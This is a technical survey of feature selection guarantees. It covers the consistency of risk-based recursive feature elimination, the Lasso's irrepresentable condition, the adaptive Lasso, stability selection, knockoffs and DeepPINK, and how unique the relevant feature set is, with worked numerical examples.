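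Dasgupta and colleagues give two counterexamples to show why the path matters. In the first, the label is always 0, x2 = −x1, and the allowed functions are c(x1 + x2). The two features always cancel, so the risk is 0. With both features removed it is also 0, so neither is needed. But removing only one leaves cx1 or cx2, which is not zero, and RFE refuses to take the first step. (The 2013 version requires only c > 0, which lets the risk come arbitrarily close to 0. The example needs a floor such as c ≥ 1. If x1 is uniform between −1 and 1, the first removal then raises the risk to 1/3.)

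The second counterexample shows that it isn't enough for the risk never to rise along the path. Let the label y be uniform between −1 and 1, and let x1 = y + 1, x2 = y − 1 and x3 = y. The allowed functions are c₁x1 + c₂x2 + c₃x3, where every weight must be at least 1 and removing a feature sets its term to zero. The loss is squared error. With all three features, the best weights are all 1. The prediction is then 3y, so the risk is the average of (2y)², which is 4/3.

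| Features removed | Lowest risk |
|---|---|
| none | 4/3 |
| x1 | 4/3 |
| x2 | 4/3 |
| x3 | 1/3 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 |
| x1 and x3 | 1 |
| x2 and x3 | 1 |
| all three | 1/3 |

The correct answer is to keep only x3, which equals the label. Removing x1 and x2, in either order, reaches this answer without ever raising the risk. But a greedy search removes x3 first, because this lowers the risk to 1/3, while removing x1 or x2 leaves it at 4/3. Removing either remaining feature would then raise the risk to 1, so the search stops with the two wrong features and can never recover x3.

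### Nested and dense classes

Both counterexamples use unusual classes of functions, in which removing a feature allows functions that were not available before. This cannot happen in a nested class, where every function available after a removal was already available before it. Linear functions whose weights can take any value between −M and M are nested, since a weight can be zero. The function spaces of dot-product kernels, where k(x, x′) depends only on x·x′, are also nested. Zeroing coordinates in both inputs gives the same dot product as zeroing them in one, so each restricted kernel function is an ordinary kernel function centred on a point with those coordinates set to zero.

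The Gaussian kernel's space is not nested. A Gaussian bump decays toward zero in every direction, so no finite sum of bumps is exactly constant along x1. But the space is dense, meaning its functions can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired. Removing a feature therefore cannot lower the lowest achievable risk, even if different functions come close to that risk after the removal.

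The conditions are much simpler in nested and dense classes. If removing all of J* does not increase the risk, then neither does removing any part of it, so every order of removing its features is a path. Any set outside these paths contains at least one needed feature. The gap ε₀ is then the smallest predictive relevance of any needed feature, measured with all the other features available. In linear regression, the conditions require that some coefficients are zero and the rest nonzero, and risk-RFE becomes ordinary backward elimination using average squared error, with a stopping rule.

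With a fixed number of features there are only finitely many sets to remove, so a positive gap exists whenever every harmful removal raises the risk. The size of the gap matters in practice because the proof requires 2δₙ to be smaller than the gap. In the earlier example with correlated features, where the label equals x1, withholding x1 raises the risk by 1 − ρ². With δₙ = n^(−1/3), the proof then requires about 1,200 examples at a correlation of 0.9 and about a million at 0.99. The real constants are unknown, so the ratio between these numbers is more meaningful than the numbers themselves.

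The remaining assumption is that J* is unique. Dasgupta and colleagues assume this while noting that it need not hold in general and that any such set would do. That is fair for prediction, but non-uniqueness can affect which features survive. If the weights in the second counterexample can take any value between −M and M, with M at least 1, the class is nested, and both x3 alone and the average of x1 and x2 have zero risk. Any of the three features can then be removed first without raising the risk. If x3 is removed first, removing x1 or x2 afterwards raises the risk to 1/4, so the search ends with two features where one would have been enough.

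With a small penalty on squared weights, risk-RFE would remove x3 first. Using x1 and x2 takes two weights of 1/2, whose squares sum to 1/2, while using x3 alone takes a weight of 1, so removing x3 gives the lowest penalty. The theorem excludes this case because there is no gap. Whichever set we choose as J*, some removal outside its paths also does not increase the risk.

The uniqueness assumption also makes the theorem weaker support for RFE than it first appears. In a nested or dense class with a unique J* and a positive gap, removing any single unneeded feature from the full set leaves the lowest achievable risk unchanged, while removing any single needed feature raises it by at least ε₀. With enough data, withholding each feature once from the full set would therefore identify the correct set without recursion. Recursion helps when features can replace one another, but exact copies violate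 the uniqueness assumption, and near copies make the gap small. So the theorem shows that recursion does no harm when the correct set is unique, but it doesn't explain why RFE often does better than ranking the features once.

### How the proof works

The proof compares the minimised regularised empirical risk with the true lowest risk R(J). For any single set J, the two differ by less than εₙ/2 with probability at least 1 − e^(−τ), where τ can be chosen freely. The error εₙ has two main parts. One comes from approximation error and is proportional to λ^β. The other comes from the difference between the sample and the population. It is proportional to 1/√(nλ) and also grows like √τ. Setting λ to n^(−1/(2β+1)) makes both parts shrink at the same rate, n^(−β/(2β+1)), which gives the rate for the threshold. This calculation assumes that the slope of the loss is at most 1, as it is for the hinge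 loss.

Suppose the features removed so far all belong to J*. If removing another one is safe, the true lowest risk stays the same. The empirical objective is within εₙ/2 of that risk both before and after the removal, so it rises by at most εₙ. If the removal is harmful, the true lowest risk rises by at least ε₀, so the objective rises by at least ε₀ − εₙ. Both bounds hold with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ).

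If the threshold δₙ equals εₙ and the sample is large enough that 2εₙ < ε₀, every safe removal produces a rise below the threshold and every harmful one produces a rise above it. The smallest rise therefore comes from a safe removal as long as one remains. The loop stops when none remain, because every rise then exceeds the threshold.

A union bound limits the probability that anything goes wrong during the run to the sum of the probabilities of the separate failures. Every round uses the same data, so the failures are not independent, but the bound doesn't require independence. After i removals there are d − i candidates, where d is the number of features, so the failure probability in that round is at most 2(d − i)e^(−τ). For a single removal order that eliminates 190 irrelevant features out of 200, the total is about 40,000 × e^(−τ), or 1.2% when τ = 15. If there are many safe orders,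 the bound has to cover every set that the search might reach, but there are only finitely many such sets when the number of features is fixed. If τ grows slowly with n, the failure probability goes to zero while εₙ still shrinks.

### When the number of features grows

So far, the number of features d has stayed fixed while the sample size n grew. In gene studies, features far outnumber patients, so it matters how fast d can grow with n before the proof fails.

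The number of comparisons is a minor obstacle. A path has about d²/2 of them, so τ has to grow only slightly faster than 2 log d, and the error depends on τ only through its square root. The complexity of the function space is a much bigger problem. For the Gaussian kernel, the entropy constant a in the bound that Dasgupta and colleagues use can grow like k₁^d for some constant k₁, because each added dimension multiplies the number of distinguishable functions. The shrinking terms in the error are only powers of n, so they can offset this growth only if d is at most a constant times log n. Going from a thousand examples to a million therefore only doubles the number of features the theorem allows.

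The limit on the number of relevant features, d₀, is even tighter. The constant in the approximation error can grow like d₀^(k₂d₀) for some constant k₂, so d₀ has to grow a little more slowly than log n. The gap must not shrink too quickly either, and it may well shrink if the new features are correlated with the old ones.

These limits may be too pessimistic. Dasgupta and colleagues call their rates for this case naive and suspect that the complexity bounds they took from the literature are far from optimal in d. They say that improving the bounds would take new mathematics. With the current bounds, the guarantee for the Gaussian kernel covers "moderately high dimensions" only in a weak sense, and microarray data are well outside it.

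### Simulations

In simulations, the method handled more features than this rate would suggest. In the hardest setting, 10 of the 200 features were relevant. With a Gaussian kernel, risk-RFE ranked all ten above the other 190 in 5% of runs with 100 examples, 72% with 200 and 100% with 400. Guyon and colleagues' criterion did so in 0%, 0% and 2%. A run that ranks nine of the ten correctly counts as a failure, so the original criterion may have come closer than its figures suggest. Risk-RFE's success rate rose with the number of examples, as selection consistency predicts.

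The 2013 version reports smaller tests. The features were uniform between −1 and 1, and the label was the sign of a weighted sum of the relevant ones. With 30 features, 7 of them relevant, risk-RFE with a Gaussian kernel made no errors in 62% of runs with 100 examples, and in every run with 200 or 400. With a linear kernel, on a similar regression problem, it made no errors in any run, even with 50 features and 100 examples. A linear kernel suits data generated by a weighted sum, whereas a method using a Gaussian kernel also has to rule out many curved functions.

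Neither criterion was consistently better when features were collinear. The theorem gives little reason to expect otherwise, because withholding a feature that is nearly a combination of others barely hurts performance. If the feature is an exact combination of others, there may be no unique correct set of features.

### Choosing the threshold

These simulations mostly test the order of removal, but the theorem also guarantees that the loop will stop in the right place if the threshold is larger than the noise εₙ and smaller than ε₀ − εₙ. The user knows neither the gap nor the constants in εₙ, and the theorem only fixes the rate, which is little help with a particular dataset. If β = 1, then n^(−1/3) and 100 × n^(−1/3) are both valid choices. With a thousand examples, the first gives a threshold of 0.1 and the second gives 10. The minimised objective never exceeds 1, so with a threshold of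 10 the loop would discard every feature. The second threshold falls below 1 only with more than a million examples.

Dasgupta and colleagues therefore use a different rule in practice. They plot the objective against the number of features removed. The curve should be nearly flat while irrelevant features are being removed and turn upwards when relevant ones start to go. They fit a straight line followed by a quadratic, and estimate the change point between the two. This is a sensible way to find the bend without knowing the gap, but the theorem assumes a threshold fixed in advance, so its guarantee does not carry over to the change-point rule. The bend may also be hard to see if some relevant features matter only slightly. In the 2013 simulations, they chose λ and the kernel width by cross-validation, which the theorem does not cover either.

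They also applied risk-RFE to real data, where nobody knows the correct set of features, so they compared methods by prediction error. When distinguishing two vowel sounds by ten acoustic features, risk-RFE kept four of the features and had a test error of 8%, compared with 14% for the best alternative. The test set contained 42 recordings of each vowel, so the difference is about five recordings. They left Guyon and colleagues' method out of this comparison because it has no built-in way to choose how many features to keep.

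On 330 days of ozone measurements from the Los Angeles area, with eight weather variables, risk-RFE kept 3.6 variables on average over 20 random splits. Its test error was 15.38, compared with 15.45 for the same kind of kernel machine with all eight variables and 19.74 for a linear model with the Lasso. Elimination barely improved the predictions, as with the gene data, so most of the advantage over the Lasso probably comes from the nonlinear kernel.

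## What do other feature selection methods guarantee, and on what conditions?

The Lasso predicted ozone worse than risk-RFE did, but the theory behind it is more precise. For linear models, statisticians know almost exactly when the Lasso finds the correct features, and it can fail on problems where risk-RFE would succeed. Other methods limit how many of the selected features are wrong instead of trying to recover the exact set.

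### The Lasso and the irrepresentable condition

Suppose the label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, y = β·x + ε, and most of the weights β are zero. The relevant features are the ones with nonzero weights. The Lasso estimates the weights by choosing b to minimise

(1/n) Σ (yₖ − b·xₖ)² + λ Σ |bⱼ|.

Giving feature j a small weight lowers the average squared error at a rate of twice the covariance between the feature and the current errors, but raises the penalty at a rate of λ. The weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless the absolute value of that covariance exceeds λ/2. An irrelevant feature will by chance have a covariance of order 1/√n with the noise, so λ must shrink more slowly than 1/√n to keep such features out.

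That is not always enough. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, proved that selection consistency also requires a condition on the correlations between features. Let C₁₁ be the covariance matrix of the relevant features, and let C₂₁ contain the covariances of the irrelevant features with the relevant ones. The *irrepresentable condition* is

|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| ≤ 1 − η for every irrelevant feature,

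where sign(β₁) lists the signs of the relevant features' true weights and η is some positive number. To check it, regress an irrelevant feature on the relevant ones, flip the sign of each coefficient whose feature has a negative true weight, and add them up. The sum must lie strictly between −1 and 1. Apart from borderline cases where it equals 1, the condition is both necessary and sufficient when the number of features is fixed. (Zhao and Yu require the Lasso to get the signs of the weights right as well, which is slightly more than selection consistency.)

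In their example, x1, x2 and e are independent with variance 1, and

x3 = (2/3)x1 + (2/3)x2 + (1/3)e, y = 2x1 + 3x2 + ε.

The input x3 is irrelevant because it adds no information about the label beyond what x1 and x2 provide. But its two regression coefficients add up to 4/3, which violates the condition.

Suppose there is so much data that chance covariances vanish, and let λ = 0.1. If the Lasso used only x1 and x2, the penalty would shrink their weights to 1.95 and 2.95. The errors would then contain 0.05(x1 + x2), whose covariance with x3 is 0.05 × 4/3, or about 0.067. This exceeds the threshold of λ/2 = 0.05, so the Lasso wrongly selects x3, and the minimum is at weights of 1.85, 2.85 and 0.15. Each unit of weight on x3 replaces two-thirds of a unit on each of x1 and x2, so it adds 1 to the sum of the weights, which the Lasso penalizes, and removes 4/3. A smaller λ brings the weight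 on x3 closer to zero but never to exactly zero, because the covariance and the threshold shrink in proportion.

If the true weight of x1 is −2 instead, the coefficients cancel to give a sum of 0, and the Lasso can exclude x3. In simulations with 1,000 examples, Zhao and Yu found that the Lasso behaved as predicted in both cases. When the condition failed, x3 entered the model first as they relaxed the penalty, and it stayed in as they relaxed it further.

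The failure comes from the method, because x3 is clearly the only input that should be removed. Withholding x3 leaves the lowest achievable squared-error risk unchanged, while withholding x1 raises it by 0.8 and withholding x2 by 1.8. With enough data, risk-RFE with linear functions would remove x3 and stop.

The condition is harder to satisfy when more features are relevant. It always holds if every correlation is smaller than 1/(2s − 1), where s is the number of relevant features, but with ten relevant features that limit is only about 0.05. Zhao and Yu also drew 1,000 random covariance matrices for each of several problem sizes. With 32 features, the condition held in 83% of the draws when four were relevant and in 1.3% when 16 were. With 256 features, 64 of them relevant, it never held. Real data may satisfy the condition more often than these random matrices did, since it also holds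 for some regular patterns of correlation, such as one that decays geometrically with the distance between features.

When the condition holds and the noise is normally distributed, the Lasso's theorem allows the number of features to grow exponentially in a power of n, compared with only log n for risk-RFE with a Gaussian kernel. This faster growth relies on the assumption that the label is linear in the features.

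### Why the signal must exceed a minimum

The irrepresentable condition keeps irrelevant features out. As *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) notes, avoiding missed features requires a second condition, that no relevant weight is too small. *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (2013) has it in its usual form:

|βⱼ| ≥ c·σ·√(log d / n) for every relevant feature,

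where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, d is the number of features and c is a constant.

No method can avoid some version of this condition. With one feature of variance 1 and normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the weight estimated from n examples has a standard error of about σ/√n. If the true weight is a tenth of that, the probability of any outcome differs by at most 4 percentage points from what it would be if the weight were zero. So a method that correctly rejects the feature 95% of the time when its weight is zero can detect it at most 9% of the time when its weight is a tenth of the standard error.

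The log d appears because the more irrelevant features there are, the more likely it is that one will look relevant by chance. If they are independent, the largest of their estimated weights will be around σ√(2 log d / n). For a dataset the size of the leukaemia study, with 7,129 genes and 72 samples, this is about half the standard deviation of the noise. A relevant gene with a smaller weight would be hard to distinguish from the irrelevant gene with the largest estimated weight.

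The risk gap in the theorem for risk-RFE serves the same purpose. Under squared loss, with independent features of variance 1, withholding a feature raises the lowest achievable risk by the square of its weight. In the example above, x1 has a weight of 2, but the other two features predict four-fifths of its variance, so withholding it raises the risk by only 4 × 1/5 = 0.8.

### The adaptive Lasso

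The Lasso admits x3 because it charges every feature the same price. Zou, in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (2006), proposed setting the prices from a preliminary fit. First estimate the weights by ordinary least squares, which has no penalty. Then run the Lasso with the penalty

λ Σ |bⱼ| / |β̂ⱼ|^γ,

where β̂ⱼ is the preliminary estimate and γ is a positive number. As the sample grows, the estimates for irrelevant features shrink towards zero and their prices rise without limit, while the prices of relevant features settle down.

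If the example with x3 has a thousand data points and noise with a standard deviation of 1, least squares will typically give x3 a weight of about 0.1 in size by chance. With γ = 1, each unit of weight on x3 then adds about 10 to the penalty. The weights on x1 and x2 that it replaces add only (2/3)(1/2) + (2/3)(1/3), or about 0.56, so using x3 no longer lowers the penalty.

Zou proved that with a suitable λ and a fixed number of features, the adaptive Lasso is selection consistent and estimates the relevant weights as accurately as if the correct set were known in advance. The irrepresentable condition is no longer necessary, and the features can be correlated in any way as long as none is an exact linear combination of the others.

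Zou tested this on a four-feature problem that violates the Lasso's condition, checking whether any value of λ selected the correct features. For the ordinary Lasso, some value did so in 55% of datasets with 60 examples and in 53% with 300 examples and less noise. For the adaptive Lasso with γ = 2, the figures were 73% and 100%. Choosing λ from the data is a further source of error. In another simulation, with 60 examples and eight features, Zou chose λ by cross-validation. The Lasso selected a median of two irrelevant features, and the adaptive Lasso selected a median of one.

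The preliminary fit is also a limitation, because ordinary least squares has no unique solution when features outnumber examples, as they do in gene studies. Zou suggested using a fit with a penalty on squared weights instead, but did not prove consistency in that setting. When least squares works, Zhao and Yu point out that discarding the features with small estimated weights is also selection consistent. So, as with risk-RFE, a much simpler procedure would also succeed in the setting that the asymptotic guarantee covers.

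### Stability selection

Selection consistency does not tell a scientist with 72 patients how many of the selected genes are likely to be wrong. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, put a limit on that number for a finite sample. Their procedure wraps around an existing selection method:

1. Draw a random half of the examples.
2. Run the selection method on that half, stopping when it has selected q features.
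3. Repeat about 100 times.
4. Keep every feature selected in at least a share π of the runs, such as 90%.

If V is the number of irrelevant features kept and d is the total number of features, then under two assumptions

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)d).

With 2,000 genes, 40 selected in each run and a cutoff of 90%, this limits the expected number of false selections to 1600/(0.8 × 2000) = 1.

The bound comes from dividing the examples into two halves. Under the assumptions, an irrelevant feature has a probability of at most q/d of being selected in one half, and at most (q/d)² in both, since the halves are independent. A feature selected in a share π of all halves must be selected in both halves of at least a share 2π − 1 of the divisions. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an irrelevant feature reaches that share of the divisions is at most (q/d)²/(2π − 1). Summing this probability over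 at most d irrelevant features gives the bound.

One assumption is that the selection method does no worse than random guessing. The other, exchangeability, is much stronger and implies that every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be selected. The irrelevant feature x3 violates it because the Lasso selects x3 in nearly every half of the data, so repeating the selection doesn't correct the mistake. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that exchangeability may not hold in real data. Still, when they simulated labels from the features of two real datasets, the number of false selections stayed close to the intended limit.

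Shah and Samworth removed both assumptions in *Variable selection with error control* (2011), but they bound a different quantity, the number of selected features that the underlying method would rarely select, whether or not they are relevant. A feature like x3, which the Lasso selects almost every time, does not count as an error under this bound.

For the Lasso, Meinshausen and Bühlmann handle such features by also multiplying each feature's penalty by a random factor in every run. In some runs, x3 drops out because its penalty is high relative to those of x1 and x2, so it is selected less often. They prove that this version can find the correct set without the irrepresentable condition if small groups of features are not too close to collinear and the relevant weights are large enough.

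The gain showed in an experiment on 115 bacterial samples with 4,088 genes, in which the values of all but six genes were shuffled across the samples. A Lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With random penalties, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled one.

RFE could be the selection method in this procedure if it kept q features in each run. But if two features are near copies, RFE may keep one of them in half the runs and the other in the rest, so neither reaches a 90% cutoff. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest also recording how often at least one member of a related group is selected.

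### Knockoffs

In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected. They call a feature irrelevant if the label is independent of it given all the other features. A feature that affects only the label's spread is relevant by this definition, but not under squared loss.

The knockoff method gives each feature a decoy, called a knockoff, generated without using the label. Swapping any set of features with their decoys must leave the joint distribution of all the features and decoys unchanged. Shuffling a feature's values would not achieve this. Suppose x1 determines the label and x2 is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. A shuffled copy of x2 has no correlation with x1 or the label, so x2 would easily score higher than its copy on many measures. A proper decoy also has a correlation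 of 0.9 with x1, so x2 gains no such advantage.

The next step is to train a model on the features and decoys together and compute an importance score for each. Wⱼ is feature j's score minus its decoy's. Any model and score will work, as long as swapping a feature with its decoy only reverses the sign of Wⱼ. For an irrelevant feature, Wⱼ is then equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have large positive ones.

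For a target rate q, which is separate from the q in stability selection, the threshold is the smallest t for which

(1 + number of Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q.

The method selects every feature with Wⱼ ≥ t. Suppose ten features have W values of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, −3, 2, 1 and −0.5, and the target is 0.2. At t = 4 the ratio is 1/6, which is below the target. At t = 3 or below, the −3 also counts, and the ratio is always at least 2/8. So the threshold is 4 and the method selects six features. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a target of 0.2 means the method selects either no features or at least five. If only three are relevant, it therefore selects either nothing or at least two irrelevant features.

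The guarantee holds for any sample size, any number of features and any relationship between features and label, but it requires knowing the exact joint distribution of the features. Candès and colleagues argue that this requirement is sometimes realistic, for example when experimenters set the features themselves or have plenty of unlabelled data. Using approximate decoys, they made twice as many discoveries in data from a genetic study of Crohn's disease as the original analysis did.

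If x2 always equals x1, the swapping rule forces the decoy of x1 to equal x1 too. A score that treats identical columns alike then gives W₁ = 0, and the method selects neither copy. This agrees with the method's definition of relevance, whereas RFE would keep one copy. With near copies, the decoys are almost identical to the features, and the method loses power (the expected share of relevant features it finds).

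### DeepPINK

Knockoffs work with any model, including a neural network. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, first gave an ordinary network all the features and decoys as inputs, and found that this often had very little power. In their design, each feature instead shares a unit with its decoy. The unit outputs a weighted sum of the two, with weights that start out equal and compete during training. These outputs go into an ordinary network with two hidden layers.

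A feature's importance is its weight in this unit multiplied by a measure of how strongly the rest of the network uses the unit. Lu and colleagues compute that measure by multiplying the later weight matrices together, which ignores the network's nonlinear steps. Wⱼ is the square of the feature's importance minus the square of its decoy's.

They tested the design at a target false discovery rate of 0.2, on simulated data with 1,000 examples and between 50 and 3,000 normally distributed features. The label, before noise was added, was a linear function of 30 relevant features in one set of problems and half the cube of a weighted sum of ten relevant features in the other.

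| | False discovery rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPINK, linear | 0.01–0.05 | 0.95–1 |
| DeepPINK, cubic | 0.02–0.13 | 0.98–1 |
| Ordinary network, linear | 0.00–0.29 | 0.40–1 |
| Ordinary network, cubic | 0.00–0.17 | 0–0.89 |

The ordinary network exceeded the target in two of its 22 settings, while DeepPINK never exceeded it and missed few relevant features even when features outnumbered examples three to one. These tests were favourable, though, because the features were normally distributed and Lu and colleagues only had to estimate how they were correlated.

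Unlike the theorems for risk-RFE and the Lasso, the knockoff guarantee holds even if training doesn't find the exact minimum of its objective. A badly trained network may have little power to detect relevant features, but if training treats irrelevant features and their decoys alike, it is no more likely to score an irrelevant feature above its decoy than below it. *SelectPFN* (2026) states that power depends entirely on the importance score, but that the method is valid whatever the model.

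Zou and Tian (2026) argue in *GRIP2* that the scores in DeepPINK and similar methods become unreliable when features are highly correlated and the signal is weak. Many sets of features then predict about equally well, and one arbitrary penalty setting determines which set the network uses. Their own score averages the size of each feature's first-layer weights over many penalty settings during a single training run. On HIV data, it recovered known drug-resistance mutations with more power than established linear methods.

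### When the feature distribution must be learned

A better score cannot make up for decoys that violate the swapping rule. For images, text or gene expression, nobody knows the joint distribution of the features, so researchers train generative models to produce the decoys. *DeepLINK* uses autoencoders, which compress the features and reconstruct them, and *DiffKnock* (2025) uses diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. The finite-sample guarantee does not automatically hold for these decoys. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (2025) notes that learned generators need a further argument, such as a bound on how much the error rate can rise when the swapping rule holds only approximately. Zou and Tian also state their guarantee only for decoys that satisfy the rule.

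If a generator misses some of the correlation between x1 and x2, the decoy of x2 has a milder form of the shuffled copy's disadvantage. Good results in simulations with normally distributed features provide little evidence about this risk. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies knockoffs to features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a neural network's internal activity, and describes normally distributed decoys as a practical choice. But such features are zero on most inputs, so normal decoys can match their means and covariances without matching their distribution.

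### The assumptions compared

| Method | Guarantee | Assumptions about the label | Assumptions about the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-RFE | Correct set as n grows | A positive risk gap in the chosen function class | One correct set, reachable by safe removals |
| Lasso | Correct set as n grows | Linear, with large enough weights | Irrepresentable condition |
| Adaptive Lasso | Correct set as n grows | Linear, with fixed nonzero weights | Fixed number, none an exact linear combination of others |
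| Stability selection | Limit on the expected number of false selections | None beyond the selection method beating or matching chance | Irrelevant features are exchangeable |
| Knockoffs, including DeepPINK | Limit on the expected share of false selections | None | Known joint distribution |

The last two guarantees concern only false selections, so a method that selected nothing would satisfy them.

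All five methods address slightly different versions of predictive relevance, and none is guaranteed to identify the features that a previously trained model uses. The network DeepPINK examines is a new one, trained with decoys among its inputs, and the guarantee concerns how features relate to the label.

In the example with x3, the Lasso fits the model 1.85x1 + 2.85x2 + 0.15x3. It wrongly selects x3 as relevant, but the three features it selects are exactly those the model's output depends on. The adaptive Lasso identifies the relevant features correctly by fitting a different model that does not use x3.

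## Is there a single correct set of features to find?

The theorem for risk-RFE assumes that exactly one set of features is correct. Whether that is true depends on the data and on what the set is for. *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) defines the *minimal-optimal* set as the smallest set of features that still allows the best possible predictions. It defines the *all-relevant* set as every feature that carries any information about the label, even if other features carry the same information.

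Someone designing a cheap diagnostic test wants the minimal-optimal set, while a biologist usually wants the all-relevant one. For example, genes for transcription factors, which switch other genes on and off, are often involved in cancer, but cells contain so little of these genes' product that microarrays measure it badly. A minimal-optimal set may well omit such a gene because genes with a clearer signal predict the label better.

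### Strong and weak relevance

A feature is strongly relevant if it carries information about the label that all the other features together lack. It is weakly relevant if the other features together make it redundant, but it would still be informative alongside only some of them, or on its own.

Suppose the label is 1 or −1, x1 is the label plus noise, and x2 is x1 plus more noise. On its own, x2 helps predict the label, but it adds nothing once we know x1, because the rest of x2 is noise. When both noises are normal with a standard deviation of 2/3, the probability that the label is 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−9x1/2)), which does not involve x2. So x1 is strongly relevant and x2 is weakly relevant. The minimal-optimal set is x1 alone, and the all-relevant set contains both.

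Nilsson and colleagues combined five such pairs into a problem with ten features and trained linear SVMs on between 10 and 100 examples. The SVMs made fewer errors with the five strongly relevant features than with all ten. Weakly relevant features can thus make predictions worse when the training sample is small, even though they carry information about the label.

A strongly relevant feature can also fall outside the minimal-optimal set if we count only classification errors. If a symptom raises the probability of a disease from 10% to 40%, the best guess is "healthy" either way, so leaving out the symptom causes no extra errors. Peña and Nilsson, in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, therefore recommend the minimal-optimal set to people who need only the predicted class, and all the strongly relevant features to people who also need to know how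 likely that prediction is to be correct.

### Why a positive density makes the minimal set unique

Nilsson and colleagues proved that the minimal-optimal set is unique and contains only strongly relevant features if the features have a strictly positive density and exact ties between the classes have probability zero. A strictly positive density means that every combination of the features' possible values can occur.

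To see why the density matters, suppose that x1 adds nothing once we know x2, and vice versa. If we plot x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical axis, the best prediction is constant along every horizontal and vertical line. If every combination of values can occur, one horizontal step and one vertical step connect any two points, so the best prediction is the same everywhere and we can drop both features instead of having to keep one of them.

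If x2 is an exact copy of x1, only points on the diagonal occur. No horizontal or vertical step connects two of these points, so the best prediction can change along the diagonal. This is why the copied-feature example has two minimal sets, one for each copy.

With a positive density, a test that withholds each feature once is selection consistent. It keeps a feature if withholding it raises the estimated risk by more than a small threshold. The result requires a learning method that approaches the lowest achievable risk for every set of features as the data grow. Withholding each feature once would also suffice under the theorem for risk-RFE. Nilsson and colleagues add that their result covers RFE "with slight modifications", but they do not specify them.

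Peña and Nilsson proved that, for discrete features, removing features one at a time and testing each feature once both lead to the minimal-optimal set. They expect the recursive version to be more reliable in a finite sample because its later comparisons involve fewer features. The theorem for risk-RFE does not establish this advantage. Forward selection, which starts with no features and adds them one at a time, has no such guarantee because it may add neither of two features that are useful only together.

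Nilsson and colleagues define the minimal-optimal set as the features that affect the output of the best possible classifier. Peña and Nilsson show that, under the same kind of conditions, these are exactly the features that raise the lowest achievable error when withheld. The two meanings of "relies on", functional dependence and predictive relevance, therefore coincide for the best possible classifier. They can differ for a trained network because it only approximates that classifier, and can do so in many ways.

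### Two harder problems

Finding every relevant feature is much harder than finding the minimal-optimal set, because ruling a feature out requires knowing that it is uninformative in combination with every subset of the others. Nilsson and colleagues proved that this requirement remains even when the data have a positive density. For any feature and any subset of the others, they construct a strictly positive distribution in which the feature is informative only in combination with exactly that subset.

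The construction uses parity, making the label depend on whether an odd or even number of features in a group are high, so the group is uninformative if any member is missing. Progressively noisier copies of one member then make the feature redundant whenever a better copy is available. With 30 features, each one has 2²⁹ (about 537 million) subsets of the others to check.

Faster methods exist for narrower classes of distributions, including jointly normal ones. One method tests each feature for dependence on the label, then repeatedly tests the remaining features for dependence on those already found, until it finds no more. In these distributions, every feature linked to the label by a chain of these dependences is relevant. RFE instead discards a feature as soon as the remaining ones can replace it.

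Finding the best set of a fixed size is also hard. Adding a feature never raises the lowest achievable risk, but Peña and Nilsson proved that any ranking of the subsets by risk that respects this rule can occur. The best pair may therefore contain neither of the two best single features. Even with a positive density and unlimited data, finding the best ten of 200 features requires comparing all 2.2 × 10¹⁶ subsets of that size, and any shorter search can do arbitrarily badly on some distributions.

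Many users of RFE fix the number of features beforehand, as in the lung cancer study that cut 106 measurements to 15. The consistency results instead support removing features until the risk starts to rise. If the chosen number is smaller than the size of the minimal-optimal set, these results do not imply that RFE keeps the best subset of that size.

### Features that nearly determine one another

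A strictly positive density rules out any feature that the others determine exactly. Real datasets contain many such features. A table may list a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a greyscale photograph may be stored as three identical colour channels. If a category with three levels is coded as three yes-or-no features, any two of them determine the third. When all three levels matter for the label, there are three minimal sets.

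Nilsson and colleagues argue that such cases are unusual in measured data, because measurement noise makes every combination of values possible. This is a fair argument that the correct feature set is usually unique, but a set that is unique only because of noise may be of little use.

Suppose nine neighbouring pixels measure the same brightness, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. The label is the true brightness, which has a variance of 1. Averaging more pixels cancels more of the noise, so all nine are strongly relevant and the unique minimal set contains all of them. With k pixels, the lowest squared-error risk is 0.01/(k + 0.01).

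| Pixels available | Lowest risk |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.00111 |
| 8 | 0.00125 |
| 1 | 0.0099 |
| 0 | 1 |

Leaving out one of the nine pixels raises the risk by only 0.00014. With the threshold of n^(−1/3) from the earlier examples, the proof for risk-RFE would need about three trillion training examples to cover a gap this small. With a realistic sample, RFE would probably keep one or a few of the pixels, and chance would largely determine which. Less noise makes the problem worse, because the gap shrinks in proportion to the noise variance. With no noise, any single pixel is enough, so there are nine minimal sets.

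### How RFE treats correlated features

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre derived a formula for this dilution in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*. Suppose that the features and the label are jointly normal, and that p features have variance 1, a correlation of c with one another, and the same covariance τ with the label. If the model is the best possible one, shuffling any one of these features raises the squared-error risk by

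2(τ / (1 − c + pc))².

With τ = 0.7 and c = 0.9, the score is 0.98 for a single feature, 0.27 for each of two, and 0.012 for each of ten.

One of their examples ranks two such features alongside four independent ones that each have a covariance of 0.6 with the label and a score of 0.72. If we rank the features only once, the correlated pair comes last among these six. RFE first removes one of the pair. The other's score then rises to 0.98 and it ranks first, even though the two features are statistically interchangeable. A feature's place in the order of removal is therefore a poor measure of its relevance.

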